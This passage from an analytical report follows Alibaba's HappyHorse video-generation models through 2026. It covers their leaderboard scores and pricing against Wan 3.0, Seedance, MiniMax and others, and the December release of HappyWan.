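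Neither Alibaba nor Artificial Analysis has explained the fall, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of HappyHorse's clips from before and after the public release. The released model may be a different version, or the voters or prompts may have changed. If Artificial Analysis kept the April clips, it could settle the matter by running the same prompts through the public API and having its evaluators compare the old and new clips without labels.

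Outsiders could try something similar with the clips people shared in April, because Machine Heart published the prompts for several of them. Those clips would make the old version look better than it was, since people tend to share the ones that turn out well.

### HappyHorse 1.1

Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1 on 22 June, eight weeks after the first version's API opened, and announced improvements ranging from motion to sound, 华尔街见闻 reported. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 I2V* is a little more specific, advertising smoother motion, natural skin textures and better close-ups. These improvements would matter most in clips of people, where waxy skin or a stiff smile is easy to notice.

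The limits on clip length, resolution and the number of reference images did not change, according to Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 R2V*.

Voters only slightly preferred HappyHorse 1.1 to version 1.0 in image-to-video with sound, despite Alibaba's long list of improvements. In August the new version ranked fifth with 1,106 points, 22 more than version 1.0. At that gap, people would choose it over the old version in about 53% of votes. In October it ranked tenth, and the gap was 19 points.

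Version 1.1 also did not bring HappyHorse back level with Seedance, and in August it was 85 points behind. If version 1.0 had stayed 14 points behind Seedance, as it was in late April, a model 22 points better would have been 8 points ahead. Whatever lowered version 1.0's score seems to have affected version 1.1 as well. The cause could be a change in voters or prompts, or a weaker public version of HappyHorse-1.0 that Alibaba then improved.

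Version 1.1's clearest improvement over 1.0 was its lower price. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V* lists $0.14 per second for 720p and $0.18 for 1080p, so a 15-second clip at 1080p costs $2.70. In October, a clip of the same length and resolution from version 1.0 cost $3.60 on Alibaba's API, according to Artificial Analysis. Alibaba's listed prices for both versions had risen 9% since August, so version 1.1 remained a quarter cheaper.

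Alibaba also began to promote the model more openly than it had in April. Caijing reported that on the day of the release, the HappyHorse team and the film and television company Hujing Entertainment (虎鲸文娱) opened a contest for AI-made films. At least 70% of each film had to be AI-generated, and at least half of that footage had to be made with HappyHorse. Gold prizes included up to $6,000 in cash and commercial work worth up to 1 million yuan. Winners could also test new versions of HappyHorse before release, which would give Alibaba feedback from experienced users as well as publicity.

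### Wan overtakes HappyHorse

In April, HappyHorse ranked about 20 places above Alibaba's best Wan model in text-to-video. By August, HappyHorse-1.0 and Wan 2.7 were level in image-to-video with sound. Alibaba released Wan 3.0 on 24 August, and by late October it was fifth in that category with 1,127 points, 66 more than HappyHorse 1.1 and 85 more than HappyHorse-1.0. An 85-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 62% in votes between Wan 3.0 and HappyHorse-1.0.

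Wan 3.0 also had features that HappyHorse lacked. It could make clips of up to 30 seconds and use PDF and PowerPoint files as input, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026). A company could turn a slide deck about a new product into a short video without writing a prompt for each shot. A 30-second clip at 1080p cost $6, or $12 per minute, which was less than HappyHorse-1.0 and slightly more than HappyHorse 1.1.

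Within five months of HappyHorse-1.0's debut, Alibaba had a model that ranked higher. For customers already using Alibaba's API, HappyHorse-1.0's drop in the ranking was mainly a reason to switch models, which they could do by changing the model name in their code.

### The leaders in autumn 2026

By late October, the top seven models in image-to-video with sound were too close to name a clear leader.

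| Rank, 26 October | Model | Score | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | $2.55 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | $9.12 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | $12.00 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | $5.76 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | $22.45 |
| 10 | HappyHorse 1.1 | 1,061 | $10.80 |
| 12 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,042 | $14.40 |

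The models' prices differ far more than their scores. Seedance 2.5 had the same score as FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs, but cost 13 times as much per minute. Part of the price difference is due to resolution, since the FLUX entry makes 720p video. HappyHorse-1.0 cost three times as much as MiniMax H3, although based on their scores, voters would be expected to prefer MiniMax's clips about 64% of the time.

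Without sound, Gemini Omni Flash led image-to-video in both August and October. Its 1,368 points in October were 12 more than MiniMax H3 had.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* ranked only models that anyone can download. MiniMax H3 was first in image-to-video with sound, with 1,133 points, and Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3 was close enough to share first place. MiniMax H3 also led the open models in text-to-video with sound, scoring 1,159 points in *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

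Three older models were on both the June and November text-to-video leaderboards, so HappyHorse-1.0's score in June can be roughly compared with MiniMax H3's in November. HappyHorse-1.0 and MiniMax H3 each led all three older models by a known number of points.

| Older model | HappyHorse-1.0's lead, June | MiniMax H3's lead, November |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 118 | 159 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 253 | 274 |
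| LTX-2.3 Fast | 235 | 323 |

MiniMax H3's lead is larger every time, by 21 to 88 points. It was probably also the stronger model for text-to-video with sound, but the prompts and voting rules had changed in between, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

Other accounts of the autumn rankings name different winners. Pinggy (2026), a software company, wrote on 12 October that Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 had taken the top of the leaderboard, but did not say which leaderboard it meant. According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a 13 November ranking based on Artificial Analysis' scores put at least one open model in the top three. So many models were nearly tied that the order could easily change from week to week or differ between leaderboards.

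Arena's voters preferred American models. Around September, Google had the top two text-to-video entries on Arena, with 1,515 and 1,511 points. IT之家 reported that in the week ending 15 November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh on Arena's video board and Wan 3.0 was eighth. Its summary of the leading Chinese video models did not mention HappyHorse.

### HappyWan

Chinese media reported the release of HappyWan on 8 December. Its 45-second clips are three times as long as those of either version of HappyHorse, and it accepts up to 70 reference inputs of different kinds. It works in dozens of languages and dialects, and users can edit a moment by giving its timestamp, according to 第一财经. If a character picks up the wrong cup at second 20, the user should be able to fix those few seconds and keep the rest.

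The large number of references could help with advertisements in which several actors, outfits and products must look the same from shot to shot. HappyHorse 1.1's nine images would run out quickly in such a scene, since three actors with two outfits each could use six of them.

The API costs 0.3 yuan per second for 480p, 0.6 for 720p and 1.2 for 1080p, so a full 45-second clip at 1080p costs 54 yuan, 快科技 reported. That is about $8 at the exchange rate CnTechPost used in its April price comparison. Per second, HappyWan costs about the same as HappyHorse 1.1 at 1080p and roughly a third less at 720p.

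A long clip saves editing work but is riskier to buy. A 15-second clip at 1080p costs 18 yuan. If 80% of clips are usable, getting three good ones costs 67.50 yuan on average, because the user repeats only the failures. At the same price per second, a 45-second clip must also be usable 80% of the time to match that cost, even though it has three times as much footage in which errors can occur. Editing one part of a clip would reduce this risk if it works reliably.

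The Video Arena uses ten-second clips, so it would not test HappyWan's main new feature. The launch reports did not give an arena score for HappyWan, whereas in April HappyHorse had a rank before its maker was known.

The most likely reading of HappyWan's name is that Alibaba has merged its two families of video models, HappyHorse and Wan, but the company does not appear to have confirmed this. A merger would fit Alibaba's decision in June to put the HappyHorse team and Tongyi, which makes Wan, into the same unit, Token Foundry. It would also stop two Alibaba models from competing for the same customers. The launch reports describe HappyWan only as a new generation of video model and do not explain whether it combines technology from both families, which team built it, or whether Alibaba will stop developing HappyHorse and Wan separately.
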